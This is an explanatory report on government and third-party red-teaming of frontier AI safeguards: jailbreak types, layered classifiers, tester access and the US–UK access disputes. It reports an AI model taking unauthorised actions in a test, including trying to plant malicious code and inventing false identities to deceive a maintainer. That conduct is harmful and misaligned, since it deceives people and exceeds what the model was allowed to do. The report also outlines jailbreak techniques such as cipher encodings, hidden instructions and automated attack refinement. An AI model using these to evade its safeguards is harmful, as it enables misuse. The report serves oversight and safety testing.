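# Pre-release red-teaming of frontier AI safeguards by governments and outside institutes, and what its results can establish

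## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the people who test them

Pre-release red-teaming means attacking an AI model's safeguards against misuse before the model's public release, so that the developer learns of weaknesses before criminals do. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and on a few kinds of misuse that could hurt many people at once, chiefly cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but they also invite government institutes, private firms, nonprofits and independent researchers to take part. At launch, they often publish a short statement of the result.

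A typical statement gives the hours of testing and adds that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most of what the safeguards forbid. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of its new model, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of tests of the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

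Such figures don't show that a model is free of jailbreaks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested the launch version of Fable 5, and within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, SC Media reported. The institute warned against treating that time as a measure of relative robustness. Its result is compatible with Anthropic's statement because the word "universal" doesn't cover every kind of jailbreak.

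### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Because the same system both refuses and helps, an odd enough prompt can get it to help when it should refuse. Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that run separately from the model, read the user's messages and the model's answers, and block an exchange that looks dangerous. After a researcher shared supposed jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals does not switch off these other safeguards, according to SecurityWeek.

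Developers also monitor past usage for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. They can restrict access too, keeping the least guarded version of a model for customers they have vetted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the company released one underlying model both as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

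Anthropic lists ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, among the uses it intends its classifiers to block every time. If a user plainly asks Fable 5 to write ransomware, a classifier stops the request, and the system notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. If the user disguises the request and the classifier misses it, the request reaches Fable 5, whose training may still lead it to refuse. If Fable 5 starts to answer, the answer can also trigger a classifier, because the code is recognizable as ransomware even when the request was disguised. A determined attacker will try to disguise the output as well, and if that works, the attacker gets the code. Monitoring may later detect the exchange and Anthropic may close the account, but that only prevents further requests.

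Anthropic stacks layers of safeguards because none is reliable alone, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. Layering also forces an attacker to search for a working method, and the search leaves traces. In 2025 UK AISI spent months attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards, with OpenAI's account bans switched off to speed the work. OpenAI reported that, towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. This last point is OpenAI's inference, since the testers were exempt from bans, and an attacker with many accounts could spread the flags among them.

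The miss rates of safeguard layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would then let one in a thousand through. But attackers look for inputs that several layers miss for the same reason. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak, built by government testers, that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the company's standard detection methods did not catch. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because patching that one exploit would have left the underlying weakness in place.

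Blocking more requests can also obstruct legitimate work, since a request to find the flaws in a piece of code may come from the engineer who has to fix them or from an attacker. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign), and it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the company said that safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security.

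### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or steering a model so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one request or a few kinds of request. For example, a tester might coax a model into explaining one forbidden step through a long and particular conversation, then have to start over for the next step. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method, such as a fixed prompt template into which an attacker can put almost any forbidden question in a domain and get an answer. Testers differ on how many questions "almost any" has to cover.

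Testers care most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone attacking a company's network or trying to make a pathogen needs help with a long series of problems, and a jailbreak that works for only one of them leaves the rest unsolved. Anthropic rates broader techniques as more severe for the same reason, since they are more likely to cover every step.

Anthropic has a further category, the minor jailbreak, which gets past a classifier but reaches only material inside the safety margin. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then into this category. The label depends on where the developer believes real danger begins, so Anthropic was judging jailbreaks of its own product against a threshold it had set itself. Outsiders can dispute that threshold, but not by showing that the classifier failed to fire, because Anthropic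 already concedes that it did.

A finding of "no universal jailbreak" is compatible with any number of narrow ones. Anthropic wrote that probably no model can ever be fully robust, and that it expected many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Pre-release testing can mean a capability test or a safeguard test. In a capability test, evaluators examine what the model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards. Because refusals would hide what the model can do, developers often give evaluators versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms for the US government's testers. In a safeguard test, the safeguards stay on, and evaluators try to find out how hard it is to reach the capability despite them.

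A release decision needs both safeguard and capability results, as an early test shows. In April 2024 UK AISI tested five language models already in public use, and its simple attacks broke the safeguards of every model whose safeguard results it published. This was not very serious in cybersecurity, where UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* records that the models could solve simple challenges written for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. It mattered more in chemistry and biology, where several models answered the institute's 600-odd expert questions about as well as people with doctorates. Safeguard results alone would not have shown this difference, and capability results alone would have left open whether ordinary users could get at the knowledge.

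A jailbreak might make a model comply but also confuse it, so that its answers are bad. UK AISI checked for this by asking the models harmless questions on related subjects, with and without the attack, and found no substantial drop in correctness. This evidence is indirect, because the institute had no reportable answer key for the harmful questions, but it counts against the view that jailbroken answers are mostly useless.

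Reports that a government institute "tested" a model often don't say what kind of test it ran. According to NIST, the British and American institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 covered cyber capabilities, biological capabilities, and software and AI development. It did not cover safeguards, although their test of a Claude model a month earlier had.

### Who does the testing

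The developer's own staff are the first to test its safeguards. They know how the safeguards work and can start before anyone outside has access. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, stated the objection to relying on developers' staff when he told the New York Times, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." The Indian Express carried the article in May 2026.

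UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By the time of the New York Times article, it had about 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in public funding. Its red team specialises in breaking safeguards. The institute shares its findings with the developer, publishes some of them, and keeps many private.

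Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. By NIST's count, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff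 at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) fear that its findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it money and standing.

Neither institute licenses models. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and Ilott and Leung, who then led it, wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses the safety of a model. The American arrangements are voluntary too. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A government can stop a model by other means, but the testers do not have that power. The US government's export controls of June 2026, for example, led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for a time.

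Private organisations do part of the work. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* notes that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, independently assessed an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The company Scale AI has built a test with CAISI of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful applications. Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models through the test and found that they mostly answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use, FedScoop reported. A fixed set of questions shows how a model responds to people who simply ask, but not how it holds up against a red team that keeps changing its approach until something works.

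In a bug bounty, the developer invites outside researchers to report weaknesses and pays for reports that qualify. According to Anthropic, bounties produce many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while specialist teams find the subtle attacks that require long familiarity with a system.

### From the first tests to continuing collaboration

UK AISI's 2024 exercise used methods that were crude by later standards, but they worked on every model tested. The testers used one attack per model, sent through an interface that any programmer can use. They tuned each attack on a small set of questions and then measured it on questions they had held back. Without an attack, most of the models rarely complied with harmful requests, although one did so up to 28% of the time on the institute's private questions. With the attack, and five tries at each question, every model complied at least once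 on almost every question.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised it access to new models before and after release, as Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported. The US and UK governments had already agreed to test together, and in November they published their joint examination of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US team tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. The UK team added its own private ones and could routinely get around the safeguards. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model on 22 October, and it was under no obligation to withhold it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* cautions that the results could not by themselves determine the model's risks, partly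 because developers may have other measures against misuse. The institutes also called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

In 2025 the institutes moved from examining safeguards towards helping developers improve them. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI says this produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers in a similar way, with far more inside knowledge than an ordinary attacker would have.

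This shift makes the early and later results hard to compare. In 2024 the American institute tested what NIST called the "built-in version" of Claude's safeguards. In 2025 UK AISI attacked OpenAI's full moderation system, which OpenAI repaired between attempts. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reported that UK AISI judged safeguards to have improved over the period, but in December 2025 still found every system it had tested vulnerable to some form of bypass, with the level of protection varying between companies. The following spring, UK AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to the Indian Express article.

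## What outside testers are given, and on what terms

How quickly a tester breaks a model's safeguards depends largely on what the developer provides. In 2024, UK AISI attacked models through the public API. By 2025, its red team had prototypes of unreleased safeguards, internal documents and versions of the models that don't refuse requests. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of this work on 12 September 2025, and together they cover most kinds of access a tester could want.

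### Levels of access

A tester with only the public interface has the same access as an ordinary customer, or an attacker who has signed up as one. Other outsiders can also find any jailbreak she finds there. If she finds none, it is hard to tell whether a classifier caught her requests or the model itself declined them, so a weak classifier can go unnoticed for a long time if the model refuses well. She may also lose her account partway through testing. And she can't begin until the model is publicly released, when anyone can already exploit the weaknesses she finds.

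Testers can start sooner if they are given an early version with the safeguards on. Anthropic gave the British and American institutes prototypes of its classifiers before they went live, while the company could still change the design. A review after launch can still find problems, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, but too late for the developer to fix them before release. However, the developer may keep changing an early version after it is tested, so the released product may differ slightly from the one the testers attacked. For ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, CAISI used early access to study the architecture and later attacked the released system.

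Classifiers typically score each exchange for how dangerous it looks and block those that score above a threshold. A tester who can't see the scores knows only whether an exchange was blocked, not how far it was over the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and two wordings of a request score 0.95 and 0.52, they look to her like equal failures, although the second nearly worked. Anthropic let government testers see the scores during testing, and says this helped them refine their attacks.

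OpenAI let UK AISI's testers read the chain of thought of some of its safety monitors, which are language models that write out their reasoning. This reasoning may show why an attack failed or succeeded, while a score shows only how close it came. A monitor might miss a dangerous request because it didn't recognise the request in disguise, or because it did recognise it but wrongly concluded that the rules allowed it. Further training might fix the first problem, while the second might call for clearer rules. Testers who can't read the reasoning have to guess at the cause from many trials. Even the reasoning is only a clue, since it isn't always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

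The deepest access is to a version that doesn't refuse, which developers call "helpful-only". Testers need it to measure capabilities and to judge their own jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model gives a poor answer about a pathogen and the helpful-only version answers the same question well, the jailbreak probably made the answer worse. Anthropic says these versions allowed precise scoring of harmful answers. It also supplied models at several levels of protection, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences.

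In December 2026, UK AISI published a result from a test without safeguards. The institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in, and set OpenAI's models to take control of part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports OpenAI's reply that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests. That may well be true, but the test provides no evidence either way, because the testers had turned those safeguards off.

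Tests of this kind can themselves be dangerous. According to Ticong, in an earlier exercise UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access with the developers' cyber safeguards off, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented false identities to win over its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. Outside testers can therefore lose access for safety reasons as well as commercial or political ones.

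Anthropic also gave testers its safeguard designs, a record of known vulnerabilities and lists of specific prohibited requests, so that they could aim at likely weak points. OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse with UK AISI and switched off selected safeguards so that the institute could attack components separately. OpenAI stresses that real attackers have none of this, and that UK AISI therefore found some failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach. That is a fair point about successful attacks, but the same advantages make a failed attack much better evidence of a system's strength than a failed attack through the public interface. Readers need to know what access the testers had to judge what either result shows.

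### Where testing is a duty and where it is a favour

In Britain, all of this access depends on voluntary agreements. UK AISI can't compel a company to share a model, and only legislation could change that, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Microsoft has signed a voluntary agreement with the institute, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, and the institute lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

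The American agreements are also voluntary. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said the centre had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow evaluation before and after release and testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. They are also meant to inform the government about the state of international AI competition.

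On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added to these arrangements. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form", though it creates classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a government-managed review window before release. It imposes no licensing, pre-clearance or permits (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), thought the new scheme might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The framework that the White House finalised in August concerns models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Tests of those capabilities need not involve the safeguards.

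An abandoned draft of the order asked for a 90-day window, and The Washington Times (2026) reported industry fears that such a long wait would delay products or keep companies from sharing models with allied countries' testers. The signed order cut the window to 30 days. Accounts differ on which release the 30 days precede. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says it is the model's broader release, while The Washington Times says it is the release to other trusted partners. If The Washington Times is right, a foreign institute that counts as a trusted partner would have to wait until the Americans had finished.

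The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial testing, but the developer's own staff may do it. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, provides for outside assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a specimen policy for an imaginary developer, includes independent external assessments both before and after a model goes on the market. METR based it mainly on the third draft of the code and did not have it checked for legal compliance, so it shows what the code's drafters intended but is not a guide to the final wording. It would not give a British or American institute a right to see a model.

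### The access disputes of autumn 2026

UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access, and on 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and that similar American bodies did get access. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a parliamentary committee much the same explanation. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

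Anthropic's reason explains why most foreigners couldn't use Mythos 5.1, but not why UK AISI lost the exception it had a few months earlier. As Ticong observes, the institute had tested the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, even though that model had also gone only to selected American organisations. Ticong also mentions that the institute had published a report of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions only weeks before, but doesn't claim that this was why it lost access.

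The dispute widened three weeks later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had examined them. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as de Zoete told the committee. Both statements can be true if American testers had access to Astra first.

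The American position is defensible because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it early, and a government may reasonably want to repair its own systems before more people have the tool. But testing in sequence uses up the weeks before launch. If American testers take their full 30 days and the company releases the model on day 31, British testers get it only when the public does. Different teams also try different attacks, as they did in the 2024 joint test. A British government spokesperson objected more broadly that the risks "do not stop at national borders".

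On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had backed down. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that this restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Reuters reported in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* that neither the White House nor the two companies it questioned had immediately responded. It is unclear how binding the original instruction was, since some reports call it a request and Butcher calls it an order. Butcher also says Mythos 5.1 was withheld because of the instruction, but Anthropic gave a different reason.

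Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the restored access the next day. Asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The access lasted at least until UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on general sale in November.

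### Evaluators inside the companies

While the governments argued about who should see a finished model first, several evaluators argued that outside testers should be looking at something else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, which outsiders can't inspect if they receive only the model.

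In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

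Anthropic moved first when it began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are to see the private material and report their conclusions publicly. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

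OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team sees only material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods, and may speak only to staff OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

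In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the scheme as meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention that stronger pledge. He is right that the published terms fall short, since assessors need OpenAI's approval for each employee they talk to, a restriction few employees face. He allows that the pilot may lead to a fuller arrangement.

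The OpenAI scheme changes the red-teaming of safeguards against misuse less than it might seem to, because none of its four projects is an attempt to jailbreak a product. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them as examining whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's own tests and monitors would detect it if they didn't.

### Money, scope and the right to publish

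Taxpayers fund government testers, who therefore depend on developers only for access to models, while private evaluators can depend on developers for money as well. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially, but a firm of Accenture's size might meet those criteria and still want to keep a valuable partner happy. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work, which removes the conflict but limits the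 work to what donors will support.

Control over scope can matter as much as money. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. This gives evaluators a definite question and makes evasive answers easier to spot. But it also lets the developer choose which claims to make, so a company that claims little can pass easily. Time also limits what evaluators can cover. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI to review the company's internal alignment tests, whereas UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 lasted months, with roughly weekly meetings.

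Outside evaluators working inside a company also need its staff to talk to them, because they may not otherwise learn which problems to ask about. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

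Publication rights vary just as widely. Apollo may publish its own conclusions about OpenAI, but OpenAI can limit how much of the evidence it publishes with them. In return, Apollo got the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is useful because readers can discount a conclusion if they know what the evaluator wasn't allowed to see.

The public had no such help with the collaborations of 2025, which it knows largely through the companies' accounts. OpenAI, for example, reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The company gave a rough number of vulnerability reports, but not how many universal jailbreaks still worked at the end or how long the last of them took to find. Outsiders would most want those missing figures, but OpenAI had no obligation to give them. UK AISI was more open about the weak points of its test in its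 own report on the Zero Energy network. It said that no human defenders had responded to the attacks, that it had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they clashed with the test set-up, and that a wrongly configured router had let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

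## How a round of safeguard testing runs

Safeguard testing is a cycle in which testers attack a developer's safeguards and report what they find, the developer repairs the weaknesses, and the testers attack again. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this work: informing governments about the risks of AI and helping developers secure their systems. Helping developers complicates informing governments, because every repair changes the system that the government wanted to know about.

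In February 2025 the institute published a recommended procedure for developers, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, along with a template of questions. According to the institute's summary, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer should state what its safeguards must achieve and list the ones it plans to use. It should then gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Red-teaming supplies part of the evidence. Developers can also run the safeguards on existing sets of requests or have AI systems search for attacks. The institute wants outsiders either to gather some of this evidence or to check what the developer has gathered.

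### Setting the target

Company policies usually list what users may not do, such as using the model for malicious cyberattacks. UK AISI recommends turning such a rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing it, because testers can then show whether the safeguards fail. The institute also suggests specifying which attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them, since safeguards that stop a curious amateur may not stop a criminal gang.

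For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the report on tests and risks published with those models in July 2026, describes the cyberattacks that worried the company most. These were intrusions into industrial control systems, attacks that spread by themselves through widely used software, and thefts from international banking systems, carried out by attackers such as mid-tier states, terrorist groups and criminal organisations. OpenAI also wanted to stop small groups with moderate skills from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. It expected serious help with any of these attacks to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. If an attacker needs only one or two good answers at a critical point, the safeguards could pass the round and still fail to stop the attack.

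The developer's list of safeguards also affects what a round can show. UK AISI distinguishes safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful help, keep dangerous people from using the system, or keep the other safeguards effective over time. A red team normally attacks only the first kind, so a developer that relies heavily on vetting its customers needs separate evidence that the vetting works.

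Next, someone has to turn the requirement into specific forbidden requests, with a rubric for judging the answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company wrote some of the requests and rubrics for its biological tests, and experts developed other rubrics matched to OpenAI's own classification of biological risks. For UK AISI's cyber test of the same model, OpenAI provided the malicious requests. Using the developer's requests is convenient because both sides then agree on what the safeguards should block. But the developer may have trained its classifiers on similar requests, in which case the classifiers will do better in the test than against a criminal who words requests differently.

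The line between forbidden and permitted requests is also hard to draw. OpenAI's outside advisers on cybersecurity argued that much authorised research into software flaws should stay available to everyone, provided researchers work on their own software, open-source software or laboratory systems and produce only defensive results. Testers will report harmless answers as failures if the line is too strict, and may get dangerous help that doesn't count as a failure if it is too loose.

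The developer and the testers also agree on time, access and tools. Four private firms began testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI published the system card. They used a connection that behaved like the product but also showed how the product's classifiers had labelled each exchange. Such a set-up has to match the product closely, because a wrong setting can make the safeguards look weaker or stronger than they will be for customers.

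### Attacking and grading

Red teams combine manual and automated attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article on UK AISI, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a chatbot. They began by asking in various ways. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually answered in detail.

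Automated methods can also improve an attack that only partly works. Anthropic reported in 2025 that government testers had built a system that refined a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it said generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers run similar searches on their own products. OpenAI used computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

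An attack produces a method and a set of answers, which graders compare with the rubric. They also need to know whether the jailbroken model is still competent. OpenAI checked this for the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found, using CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could still solve 10.0% of the tasks.

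A grader who read only single answers would have missed how much work the attacker could finish. A grader who lacks expertise may also mistake fluent but useless instructions for dangerous ones, or judge a correct answer harmless because it uses unfamiliar terms.

### Reporting and repair

The testers then send the developer a report detailed enough for its engineers to reproduce the attack. In 2025, UK AISI sent OpenAI a dozen or more reports on its biological safeguards. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering in some cases and how it enforced its policies in others. It also trained some classifiers further on particular weaknesses.

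Some of the weaknesses came from how OpenAI had put the product together, which let harmful material enter or leave by routes that didn't trigger moderation. A better classifier may not fix such a flaw if the material never reaches the classifier. OpenAI found tests of the complete product especially useful because testers who attack one component at a time can easily miss the gaps between components.

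The reports on Anthropic's safeguards also led to small and large repairs. On models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, CAISI and UK AISI found weaknesses in the company's classifiers before and after release. Some attacks used hidden instructions or false statements to make a classifier misjudge the text, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses. Others disguised harmful text with ciphers. Anthropic says it improved its detection so that it could recognise such text whatever the encoding. That is a strong claim, because attackers can keep inventing new encodings, and the testers also found universal jailbreaks that disguised text in ways tailored to Anthropic's defences.

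A repair can block the reported attack without removing its cause. Suppose testers report a jailbreak that wraps forbidden questions in an unusual format, and the developer trains a classifier on a few hundred examples of it. The classifier may have learned to recognise harmful questions better, or it may have learned only to recognise the format, in which case an attacker could get past it by switching to a different one. In 2025 OpenAI used a set of universal jailbreaks found by UK AISI both to improve its monitors and to measure them, so a better score on that set is weak evidence about how the monitors would handle new jailbreaks. To learn more, a developer can hold some examples back from training or, better, ask the testers to adapt their attack to the repaired system.

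The CyberGym result has the same limitation. After OpenAI strengthened GPT-5.6's safeguards, the success rate of its best automated jailbreak fell from 10.0% to zero. The repair worked against that attack, but an attacker who changed methods might still get through.

Repairs can also block legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and accepts that this will hinder some harmless users. It lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Developers need to test a repaired system on harmless requests as well as on the attack, because otherwise they can make the product much less useful without noticing.

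### Testing the repaired system

UK AISI broke the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in six hours in spring 2026, which shows what happens when the retest fails. The New York Times reported the break without naming the model, but the details match GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious request OpenAI had provided, including in long tasks where the model used tools.

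OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, though it didn't publish what they were. It gave UK AISI a version to test, but a configuration problem in that version kept the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. The six-hour figure therefore describes the safeguards before these updates, and UK AISI never established whether the released ones were stronger.

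OpenAI ran separate campaigns with outside expert red-teamers. The final configuration blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak from those campaigns, but OpenAI already knew about these attacks when it finished the safeguards. It didn't report whether the final configuration also blocked UK AISI's jailbreak.

UK AISI tested the next family of models, GPT-5.6, in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to its findings. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the launch, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, and some allowed it to carry out long tasks that involved finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

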